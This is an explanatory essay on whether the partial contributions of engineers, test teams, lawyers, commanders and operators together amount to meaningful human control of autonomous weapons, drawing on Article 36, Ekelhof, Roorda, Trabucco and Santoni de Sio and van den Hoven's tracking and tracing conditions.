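# Whether many partial human controls add up to meaningful control of autonomous weapons

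## Autonomous weapons, partial controls and the question of their sum

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. People still determine much of what it does. Engineers choose the data from which its software learns to recognise a target, test teams measure how often it errs, lawyers advise on whether a state may field it, commanders decide where and for how long it may search, and an operator launches it. None of them fully controls the weapon. Military lawyers, philosophers and diplomats disagree over whether such partial controls can together amount to meaningful human control, which is the kind and degree of control people need to direct the use of force and answer for it. Some of them think that control divided among so many people is only nominal.

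### What the definition takes in

On 4 September 2026, states at the United Nations agreed by consensus on a characterisation close to this definition. They did so in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the characterisation, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

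A weapon remains in this class even when humans make choices beforehand. Under an earlier draft by the experts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The dispute is therefore about how much human input is enough, and from whom.

Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the nodes that spot a candidate target, confirm it and fire may change with the circumstances, and people cannot always say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. If that combination changes, the list of people who helped to shape the weapon's behaviour changes too.

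Most of those people do their work long before any attack. A weapon's life cycle runs from design through testing, legal review, deployment and use to later changes and review. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, identifies three stages at which human judgement enters: design and development, operational planning, and the planning and conduct of the engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also gives weight to the early stages. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls rules on realistic testing and on predictable, reliable targeting functions essential for meaningful human control.

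### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons for legality. The organisation was responding to an inconsistency in British policy. A minister had assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law.

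In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the organisation replied that a promise of human control meant little until the government explained what the control consisted in. Somebody would always set certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Article 36 then named three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete:

- Information: the operator and the others who plan an attack need to know enough about the target area, the reasons why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
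- Action: a human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for what follows.

All of this applied to individual attacks. One attack may include several objects, but according to Article 36, control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves on to other attacks that each require fresh thought about target, context and effects.

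People soon dropped the qualification. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that they were using the phrase without saying whether humans were supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. In a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that policymakers still had to define the control they wanted.

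Trabucco doubts that the three original requirements make up a distinct standard, even together. She argues that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, that a positive act by the operator sacrifices the speed for which armed forces want autonomy, and that accountability comes after the attack, too late to affect what the weapon does. Her last objection is the weakest because, as Roff and Moyes point out, people who expect to face consequences behave differently beforehand, including those who design and test the weapons.

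The threshold remains in dispute. The US Department of Defense prefers the term "appropriate human judgment". In November 2026 the parties to the convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty and gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

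### Why a person in the loop does not settle the matter

Another way to state the requirement is that a human must be "in the loop", so that the weapon cannot strike until that person acts. An autonomous weapon by definition has nobody in that position when it engages a target. If control requires a person in the loop, no amount of earlier work can make up for the absence, but there is at least some reason to doubt that control does require one. There are good reasons to doubt that a person in the loop is enough for control. If it were enough, the earlier work would hardly matter.

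*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains why a human's presence is not enough for meaningful control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. They may also lack information and options, as when their whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone whose deliberate act makes a real causal difference may not understand what the system can and cannot do.

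The way a screen presents information can also influence the operator's decision. Trabucco suggests that an operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be an enemy force may respond differently from one who reads that there is a 5 percent chance it is not. She imagines a drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle fifteen seconds away from a residential area. With one second left, while the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires without permission and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers designed the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

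Scholars disagree about whether control requires a person in the loop. Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep sufficient control with no operator involved at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since they think control does not require nearness in space or time, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. Among states, Türkiye joined the 2026 consensus on the understanding, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of use.

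Existing weapons give the doubters some support. Ships carry anti-missile systems that fire in response to sensor signals. Article 36 noted in 2013 that the case for their lawful use rests on the operator both understanding how the sensor works and controlling where or for how long it runs. This already combines two partial controls, though one person may supply both.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

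If people far from an attack can have control over it, they can also be to blame for it. This raises two older problems. One is the responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines, arguing that their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible for a war crime, and rejected each.

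The problem of many hands arises, with or without intelligent machines, when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can fairly hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980 while writing about public officials, whose decisions pass through so many offices that nobody seems to have made them. Thompson argued that officials could still be judged individually on their own contributions, and he opposed both putting all the blame on the official at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation.

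An autonomous weapon can raise both problems at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The philosophers' "tracing" condition requires someone who both understands the weapon and expects to answer for its use, and nobody here does both. This leaves a gap between contributions, meaning that control requires something no contributor supplies, often because each assumes that another does.

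### Five people and one munition

In a hypothetical case, five people have each contributed to the control of a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. It searches a 10 km by 10 km square for 60 minutes and strikes mobile radar vehicles without a person confirming the target.

| Contributor | What the person settles | What the person does not settle |
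|---|---|---|
| Engineer who chose the training images | Which vehicles the software takes for mobile radars | Where, when and amid what traffic anyone will use it |
| Test director | The conditions under which the team measures errors | Whether the next battlefield resembles the test range |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the state may field the weapon, and for what kinds of use | Any particular attack |
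| Commander | The area and the time | How the software tells a radar from a lorry |
| Operator | The moment of launch, and whether to abort | Which vehicle the munition picks |

This is a favourable case for an autonomous weapon. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, and the ICRC sees a significantly lower risk of hitting something civilian with such targets than with, say, a bus that carries soldiers one day and ordinary passengers the next. Even so, much remains uncertain at launch. A lorry doing 60 km/h crosses the square in ten minutes, so the traffic there could change completely several times before the search ends, and the commander's information about the area becomes outdated just as quickly. The operator can abort, but this helps only if they can see a problem in time.

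### What it would mean for the contributions to add up

A contribution is one person's or team's share in determining what the weapon does. It is thin if it would not count as meaningful control on its own. Distributed control is control that many people exercise through such contributions at different times. If each of the five contributions is thin, can the five together be meaningful human control?

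Logic alone does not settle whether partial controls add up to meaningful control. A jury can convict although no juror could do so alone, but only because a procedure combines the jurors' votes. The links between the five contributors may therefore matter as much as what each of them does. A test director who knows where commanders plan to use the munition contributes more than one who never learns this, even if both run the same tests.

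The answer also depends on how much human control one considers meaningful. Anyone who agrees with Asaro will say that the partial controls do not add up to meaningful control, unless a launch up to an hour before the strike counts as a near-time decision, while someone who thinks the commander's choice of area and time is already enough will deny that this contribution was small.

Writers who consider the whole life cycle also disagree about whether partial controls add up to meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes list predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability, which they describe as "cumulatively" constituting meaningful human control. However, they are adding up conditions rather than the control exercised by different people, and they insist that every attack needs human legal judgement, which orders from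 higher levels of command cannot replace. Merel Ekelhof looks for control in the targeting process, the military procedure that leads from objectives through target approval and weapon choice to the attack and its assessment. Trabucco sets out the stages of the life cycle but expressly declines to claim that together they amount to meaningful human control.

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "add up", which can refer to limits on the weapon, to understanding or to responsibility.

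Restrictions set by different people add up if together they confine the munition tightly enough. The engineer limits the type of target, the commander limits the place and time, and the operator can end the search. These restrictions can work together even if the people who set them never meet.

Understanding does not add up as easily. It adds up if what the five people know, taken together, amounts to knowing what the munition will do in this square during this hour. But they have to share what they know, just as five people who each hold one digit of a code must talk to one another to open the safe, and the engineer and the commander may never have spoken.

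When the munition destroys the wrong vehicle, responsibility adds up if the contributors' shares of it cover all of the harm. Philosophers have built formal accounts of the problem of many hands to work out when they do.

The answers can differ. Over an empty desert, the limits may keep the munition from harming any civilian, even though the five contributors together cannot say how its software tells one vehicle from another. But suppose the commander knows that the software mistakes civilian weather-radar trucks for military radars and sends the munition over a busy town anyway. If it destroys a truck, the commander is clearly responsible, even though the limits were far too loose.

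## Control spread over the targeting process and the weapon's life

Armed forces divided control of weapons among many people long before autonomous weapons existed. Merel Ekelhof, who wrote her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on how militaries choose and attack targets, thinks the debate over meaningful human control has largely missed this. Diplomats and campaigners want humans to keep control, which assumes that humans have it now. Ekelhof examined an ordinary air strike to see whether they do.

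Ekelhof studied practice as well as official doctrine, because doctrine leaves a great deal to the judgement of the people who apply it. She attended targeting courses, took part in wargames, observed exercises and spoke, formally or informally, with more than fifty practitioners (*Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, 2018). They included intelligence officers, planners, weapon operators, commanders and legal advisers of different nationalities. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. The interviewees remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot check most of what they told her, but civilians seldom get such access. She also made the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), and in her thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019).

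### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof takes NATO's targeting process as her framework. Before it starts, the alliance's political body, the North Atlantic Council, decides that military intervention is necessary, sets the objectives and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then takes over. The process has six phases:

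1. The commander turns the political objectives into concrete military tasks.
2. Staff develop, check and rank possible targets.
3. Planners match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, and the commander adjusts the tasks accordingly.

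In practice the phases overlap and staff go back and forth between them. Ekelhof argues that militaries select their targets in the second phase, although people who discuss autonomous weapons concentrate on the fifth, because that is when somebody fires. In the second phase, for instance, analysts study an enemy air-defence network as a system and look for points where an attack would serve the commander's aims. This can take months. Other staff check whether the intelligence is right, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and what it might do to civilians. After meeting a board that includes legal and political advisers, the commander approves, rejects or suspends each target.

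None of this has to involve a weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that targeting was 85 to 90 percent intelligence work. She does not insist on the figure, but if it is roughly right, a debate about the moment of firing leaves out most of the people involved.

### A bomb through the clouds

Ekelhof's best-known illustration appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post in which she writes for herself and not for the organisation. An F-16 pilot has to attack a military compound with JDAMs (Joint Direct Attack Munitions), bombs that steer themselves by GPS. The mission is a typical one that she put together mainly from interviews, since little has been written about what aircrew do. It runs as follows:

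- Briefing: The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points and a recommendation on how many bombs of what type to use. The package also contains an estimate of collateral damage, which is low as long as everyone keeps to the prescribed precautions, and a weather forecast of thick cloud and heavy rain at night.
- Find: The pilot follows pre-programmed coordinates to the area from which the bombs can reach the target. This is mostly navigation.
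- Fix: On another night the pilot might use the aircraft's sensors to identify the target. Here the cloud hides it, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and the staff who validated the target before take-off.
- Track: The compound does not move, so the pilot has little to do but keep flying.
- Target: This step deals with law, policy, collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already considered all of these. The pilot only has to make sure that the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact are in the computer. Because the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without asking again.
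- Engage: A computer suggests the best moment for release. The pilot "pickles", which is to say presses the release switch, and the bombs find their way to the coordinates by satellite signals.
- Assess: The pilot reports back but has probably seen little of the result, so others may have to collect more information.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether bombing it is lawful. The pilot trusts superiors to have done both properly, and trusts the computer and guidance system to do the rest.

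### From the cockpit to the organisation

Does this pilot exercise meaningful human control? Article 36 has said that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not. One could reply that the pilot does make an informed decision, because the pilot expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. In the ICRC post, Ekelhof mentions both answers and suggests that the question itself may be the wrong one. She would rather ask how the military organisation can or cannot ensure meaningful control over critical targeting decisions. Her argument comes to this:

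1. In accepted military practice, the person who releases a weapon often lacks informed control over the attack.
2. Other people have made the critical decisions earlier, including what to attack, with which weapon and at what risk to civilians.
3. So control over the attack belongs to the organisation, and many people exercise it in different phases of the process.

The claim about earlier decisions is well supported, since the written doctrine and Ekelhof's interviewees agree on it. How often operators lack informed control is less clear. The F-16 case makes it plausible that they lack it in planned strikes in bad weather, but a pilot who can see the target knows more, and Ekelhof gives no figures for how common either situation is.

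Even if both claims are true, they show only that armed forces divide up the work. The conclusion that the divided work amounts to *meaningful* control also depends on assuming that the F-16 strike was under meaningful control. Most participants in the debate assume something like this when they speak of "maintaining" human control. The case is effective against them because anyone who accepts the F-16 strike cannot consistently demand that every operator of an autonomous weapon personally see the target and judge whether the strike is lawful.

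But someone convinced that whoever releases a weapon must understand the attack may instead conclude that, for years, air forces have been bombing without meaningful human control on cloudy nights. Showing that the practice is routine does not refute this. Ekelhof's description cannot settle the dispute either, because it covers who does what, and the dispute is about how much control is enough. She partly accepts this, writing that the concept of meaningful human control "could still play an important role" in setting the threshold of what is acceptable, provided that people apply it to the distributed process.

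There is fairly good reason to think that the F-16 strike meets a reasonable threshold for meaningful control, but it supports the case for distributed control less than one might expect. A commander with authority over the campaign approved the strike on this particular compound after staff had checked the intelligence, lawyers had given advice and planners had estimated the civilian harm. That approval may come close to meaningful control by itself. If so, control has mostly moved from the cockpit to headquarters. The case would then show that the person in control need not be the one who presses the switch, but not that several people who each lack meaningful control can have it together.

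The earlier phases affect who gets hurt. Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The research concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, not just the aircraft. This supports her view that people should not look at the weapon alone.

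Her own research also shows that prepared targets can run out quickly. In the Balkans at the end of the 1990s, over Libya in 2011 and against the Islamic State, NATO members found they could use them up within days or weeks. After that, she warns, forces can end up hitting whatever targets appear. The months of analysis that make the F-16 strike look well controlled may therefore be missing from strikes later in the same war.

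### From coordinates to categories

A JDAM flies to coordinates that people gave it, whereas an autonomous weapon is launched to find something that fits a description. The loitering munition from the earlier example, which spends an hour searching a 10 km by 10 km square for mobile radars, lacks almost all the features that made the F-16 case reassuring.

| Question | Bombs on the compound | Munition searching for radars |
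|---|---|---|
| What will it hit? | The compound that the commander approved | Whatever vehicle the software takes for a mobile radar |
| Where? | At known coordinates | Anywhere in 100 square kilometres |
| When? | Soon after release | At any time in the next hour |
| What did the lawyers consider? | This target | A type of target in a given area |
| Whose surroundings did planners study for possible civilian harm? | The compound's | Those of any place where a radar might turn up |

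To learn which civilians might be within 500 metres of the explosion, planners have to study about 0.8 square kilometres for the compound. For the munition, they have to study the whole square, which is more than 120 times as large, and their findings have to remain true for an hour. Their work is still useful, because they can choose an empty square, for example. But they are assessing a range of possible attacks, and the software determines which one happens.

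Ekelhof does not claim that the F-16 case carries over to autonomous weapons in dynamic targeting. The mission is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff identify a target early enough to schedule an attack. In dynamic targeting, staff did not expect the target or did not find it in time, so they go through much the same steps under greater time pressure. A pilot on such a mission may take off knowing only which area to patrol, and may then receive too little information to know what type of target they are attacking. Ekelhof maintains that control is distributed here as well, although the pilot's role in ensuring that the attack is lawful may be very different. In *Lifting the Fog*, however, Ekelhof says that autonomous technologies raise distinct issues in dynamic targeting, and leaves them for later work.

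Critics have focused on this kind of targeting. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to the Dutch "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan the attack. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, and deeply problematic if no human restrains the weapon after deployment, especially where there are civilians.

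They do accept that when people already know a military target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty, humans have in effect made the targeting decision at the planning stage. This applies to the compound but not the radars. Even for mapped targets, they want a human to approve the attack. They also list loitering among the features that call for closer human control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour less predictable.

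### Roorda's central decision

Three years before Ekelhof's case study, *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) used the same NATO procedures to argue that humans can control weapons that find their own targets. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish between military and civilian targets, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Roorda argues that no rule requires an autonomous weapon to be able to make these judgements itself, although many critics infer that it must. The law is concerned with the effects of decisions to attack, so a weapon that is poor at telling a tank from a lorry may be lawful in a place with no lorries. People therefore have to decide where a weapon with given abilities may operate.

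Their decisions culminate in what he calls the central decision. Every attack has a moment after which humans can no longer influence its direct violent effects. For a sniper, it comes with the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that people can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it identifies one, it comes at launch, before the platform fires any munition.

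Whoever lets the process go past this point must expect the effects to meet military and legal requirements. According to Roorda, this calls for knowledge of at least five things:

- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have
- how the situation might change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence is
- the military and legal requirements themselves

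If the person is not convinced, they should postpone the decision and continue planning, or call off the attack. To reduce the uncertainty, planners can name more specific targets, choose target types that do not resemble anything civilian nearby, shrink the area, shorten the mission, collect more intelligence, seal off the area, warn people in advance, or pick a different weapon. Roorda concludes that states can lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and humans keep making the critical decisions.

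Roorda's account is similar to Ekelhof's, but they disagree about whether there is an ultimate decision. Ekelhof thinks that the usual idea of meaningful human control wrongly assumes one, when in practice discretion is spread over many people. Roorda keeps the ultimate decision and treats everybody else's work as preparation for it. On his view, the contributions have to give one person enough knowledge to decide well, but they do not have to add up to control directly.

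This makes the F-16 pilot a difficult case for Roorda. Nobody can call the bombs back once they have left the aircraft, so the central decision falls to the pilot, but the pilot cannot see the compound or its surroundings and has not examined the intelligence. If whoever makes that decision must have the relevant knowledge, a routine strike fails the test. The strike passes if the pilot can rely on colleagues who have that knowledge, but control then depends on whether those colleagues did their work well and passed it on, which is close to Ekelhof's view. Roorda does allow for trust in describing NATO's fourth phase, where commanders impose stricter or looser limits depending on how far they trust the assigned unit to comply with the rules.

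With the loitering munition, the point of no return comes at launch or, if the operator can abort, at the last moment when an abort would still work. The person deciding at that point has to anticipate up to an hour of changes on the ground. Roorda describes a paradox in which commanders may want to restrict a weapon more as it becomes more sophisticated, because they don't understand how it would respond. He regards this as a reason for planning safeguards, but commanders need that understanding to set them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that they have it.

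The NATO procedure itself also poses a difficulty. Roorda distinguishes specific targets that staff have fully developed, such as one enemy vehicle at one location, from targets that merely belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a member of such a set turns up during operations, staff normally have to collect more data on it and nominate it, and someone with the authority to do so must approve the attack. An autonomous weapon that finds its own tanks skips these steps for each tank. The decision to launch has to replace them, so a state that launches such a weapon is not quite following the procedure on which Roorda bases his confidence.

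Roorda also expects less of meaningful human control than many others do. He takes it to require control that results in the lawful use of force, and considers the concept redundant because existing law and good procedure already ensure this. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want human control to prevent breaches of the law, but they want it to keep people accountable and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life, bodily integrity and property as well. Someone who shares these aims could accept all of Roorda's claims about lawful effects and still find the control he describes insufficient.

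### Decisions made before there is a target

Ekelhof's case and Roorda's argument both concern targeting, and in both the weapon already exists when planners choose it in the third phase. Starting there leaves out little for a JDAM, because its engineers determined how reliably the bomb reaches its coordinates but not what is located there. The engineers of an autonomous weapon, however, help determine what it will treat as a target. A software team has therefore already done part of the selection that Ekelhof finds in the second phase, perhaps years before the war.

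Lena Trabucco extends the analysis to this earlier work in *AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons and Human Control*, three articles in volume 106 (2025) of the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Studies*. She keeps the three stages of her earlier essay and asks who makes which decisions at each. Her summary of the articles in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, describes human control as a series of judgements that people build into a system over its lifetime.

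Designers choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, set up the tests and decide what operators will see on their screens. These choices are legal as well as technical. If the data do not represent the targets and civilians the weapon will encounter, the weapon may systematically misidentify targets. Trabucco therefore wants lawyers involved from the beginning, because otherwise engineers end up making decisions about legal compliance by default.

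Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against which kinds of target. They also have duties outside Ekelhof's targeting process, such as training their units on the new system, overseeing updates and arranging a new legal review if an update substantially alters the weapon. Trabucco thinks the limits commanders set can matter more than a last-minute intervention. She concedes that they rarely know fully how a system will perform, because no tests can cover everything a clever adversary might do. She thinks they need to know the weapon's risks but not how to program it, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of bullets. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because bullets behave much the same from one battlefield to the next, while software trained on one set of images may not.

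Operators authorise updates or adjustments to guide the weapon, monitor what it does, and stop an engagement that may break the law or depart from the mission. Trabucco suggests that operators, whom the public tends to regard as the main safeguard, in some ways have the least control of all. They may trust the machine too readily, lose concentration after hours of inactivity, or be too slow to keep up with the machine when they need to act. If the interface hides how uncertain the system is, or restricts their ability to override it, their intervention becomes "more symbolic than substantive".

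According to Trabucco, looking at the whole life cycle also reveals a risk that people will assume human control exists when in practice it does not. She therefore asks states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Her warning applies to life-cycle accounts as well, because a long list of people who influenced a weapon is easily mistaken for a list of people who controlled it. Suppose the engineer of the loitering munition never thought of weather radars, and the training images include none. The munition may then attack a meteorologist's truck. The engineer's choice of images caused the error, but nobody made any judgement about weather radars. Such influence contributes nothing to human control, however early in the life cycle it occurs.

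Judgements made at the design stage are also fixed by the time of the attack. The commander can move the square when refugees start to cross it, and the operator can abort, but the engineer cannot revise anything while the munition is in the air. Somebody else must therefore notice when the engineer's assumptions no longer hold.

In the earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco asked whether developers have meaningful human control because they create the system's architecture, but did not answer the question. The later series does not answer it either. It describes control as distributed, but lists how to put "meaningful" control into practice as one of the questions for further work.

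Some of the judgements that look human may also come partly from machines. Ekelhof describes the beginnings of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first set out to automate the analysis of drone video when analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the footage. Discussions of autonomous weapons tend to ignore such software because it does not fire anything. But it can determine which images an analyst sees and whether they carry a label such as "weapon" or "combatant", and so influence which targets reach the commander. Ekelhof thinks such tools could improve people's understanding of the battlefield and even increase their control, but she warns of an "unacceptable loss of human control" if armed forces adopt them carelessly, because each decision in the chain limits the ones that follow. When a commander approves a target from a list that software has narrowed down, the selection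 is not entirely a human contribution.

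## The tracking and tracing conditions

The engineer who never thought of weather radars influenced but did not control what the munition did to the meteorologist's truck. We need a theory of control to say which influences amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took theirs from the debate about free will, which concerns what kind of control makes people responsible for their ordinary actions.

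Some philosophers in that debate hold that responsibility requires a special power to escape causes such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists deny this, and recent ones think responsibility depends on the capacity to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with the compatibilists for a practical reason. If responsibility does not depend on a power that only humans have, handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically destroy it. Their account is therefore of little use to someone who thinks it wrong in principle to let a machine decide about life and death.

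### Guidance control

The account builds on *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism behind the action, meaning whatever process led to it. The mechanism has to meet two requirements:

- It is moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, if there were a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason and lead the person to act on it.
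- It is the person's own. The person has taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this, and having good evidence for both beliefs.

An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may agree that he ought to help but be unable to leave the house, because the mechanism behind his actions does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, has adopted the coin as a way of deciding and cannot blame it for the result.

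Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a mechanism within a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen it to include everything through which people carry out an attack: the weapon, its software, the operator's screen and the people who work with them. This is natural enough for responsiveness, since we can ask how any system would behave if things were different. It is harder for ownership, because people can own their habits, but it is not obvious who owns a mechanism made up of several people and a weapon.

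### Tracking

To say what responsiveness means for such a system, the two philosophers borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumed, he won the real match too. The viewer's belief is true and well founded, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires a belief to vary with the facts, and he expresses this in "if it were otherwise" conditionals. For the loitering munition they would be:

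1. If the vehicle were not a military radar, the software would not classify it as one.
2. If the vehicle were a military radar, the software would classify it as one.

Suppose the test team shows the software 1,000 vehicles, none of them a weather-radar truck, and it classifies every one correctly. The result supports both conditionals for the kinds of vehicle in the test, but it doesn't show whether conditional 1 holds for a meteorologist's truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They accept that such software won't be perfect and that people have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

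Tracking requires the system to respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. Suppose the commander learns of a ceasefire 20 minutes after launch and no longer has any reason to destroy radars. The relevant conditional is now "if the commander had no reason to strike, the munition would not strike". The munition cannot detect the ceasefire, but the operator can learn of it, and the operator is part of the system. The conditional is therefore true if the abort link works, but false if the enemy is jamming it, in which case the munition will go on searching for another 40 minutes. The conditional is false even if no radar turns up in that time and nobody gets hurt, so a harmless flight may still have been out of control, just as a belief that is true by luck may not be knowledge.

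The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the effects. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean that somebody must be able to show that the conditionals are true.

Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on what people have told each other. The philosophers give the example of a fuel gauge that always reads 10 percent too high. It tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Likewise, a weakness in the munition's software matters less if the commander has been told about it.

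The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A weapon can be under control even if it does not follow the operator's reasons in every situation, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers, programmers or legislators. The tracking condition is therefore compatible with distributed control. The munition may ignore lorries for the engineer's reasons and stay out of the town for the commander's, without either person needing to know the other's reasons. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, the condition itself does not indicate which reasons are relevant, and societies have to decide this case by case.

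### Tracing

Tracing replaces ownership. In the familiar example of drunk driving, the driver may be unable to respond to reasons when the accident happens but was able to when deciding to drink, so responsibility traces back to that decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person at two times to many people. Van den Hoven had earlier discussed pilots whose aircraft avoid collisions automatically. Before flying, pilots should check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but didn't is responsible for being unable to do it later. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

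The tracing condition requires "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame or praise them for those effects, given their role.

Write U(x) for "x understands the system" and A(x) for "x understands that they are answerable for it". Tracing then requires

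∃x (U(x) ∧ A(x)),

which means that some one person has both kinds of understanding. This does not follow from

∃x U(x) ∧ ∃y A(y),

which means only that somebody has the one and somebody, perhaps a different person, has the other.

A system can therefore satisfy tracking by responding to many people's reasons, but it cannot satisfy tracing through two people who each meet only part of the requirements. This is why tracing fails in the philosophers' case of the programmers and the commanders, even though the two groups together meet every requirement. The following table applies the case to the munition, supposing that its software mistakes some weather-radar trucks for military radars, and shows what would and would not close the gap.

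| What changes | Engineer | Commander | Is tracing satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Understands the software but does not feel answerable | Feels answerable but overestimates the software | No |
| The army trains the commander | As before | Understands the software and feels answerable | Yes |
| The engineer learns that they will have to answer for the weapon's use | Understands the software and feels answerable | As before | Yes |
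| Ten more people join, each in the position of the engineer or the commander | As before | As before | No |

So adding contributors does not help if each brings only half of what tracing requires, but moving knowledge or answerability from one person to another does.

The case in which the engineer learns that they are answerable also shows a weakness in the definition. The engineer now satisfies tracing on their own, but the commander is still about to send the munition over weather radars. Unless the engineer can warn the commander or stop the launch, the attack will go ahead as before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more, since they say tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. But their definition mentions only understanding, so it would need to add the power to act.

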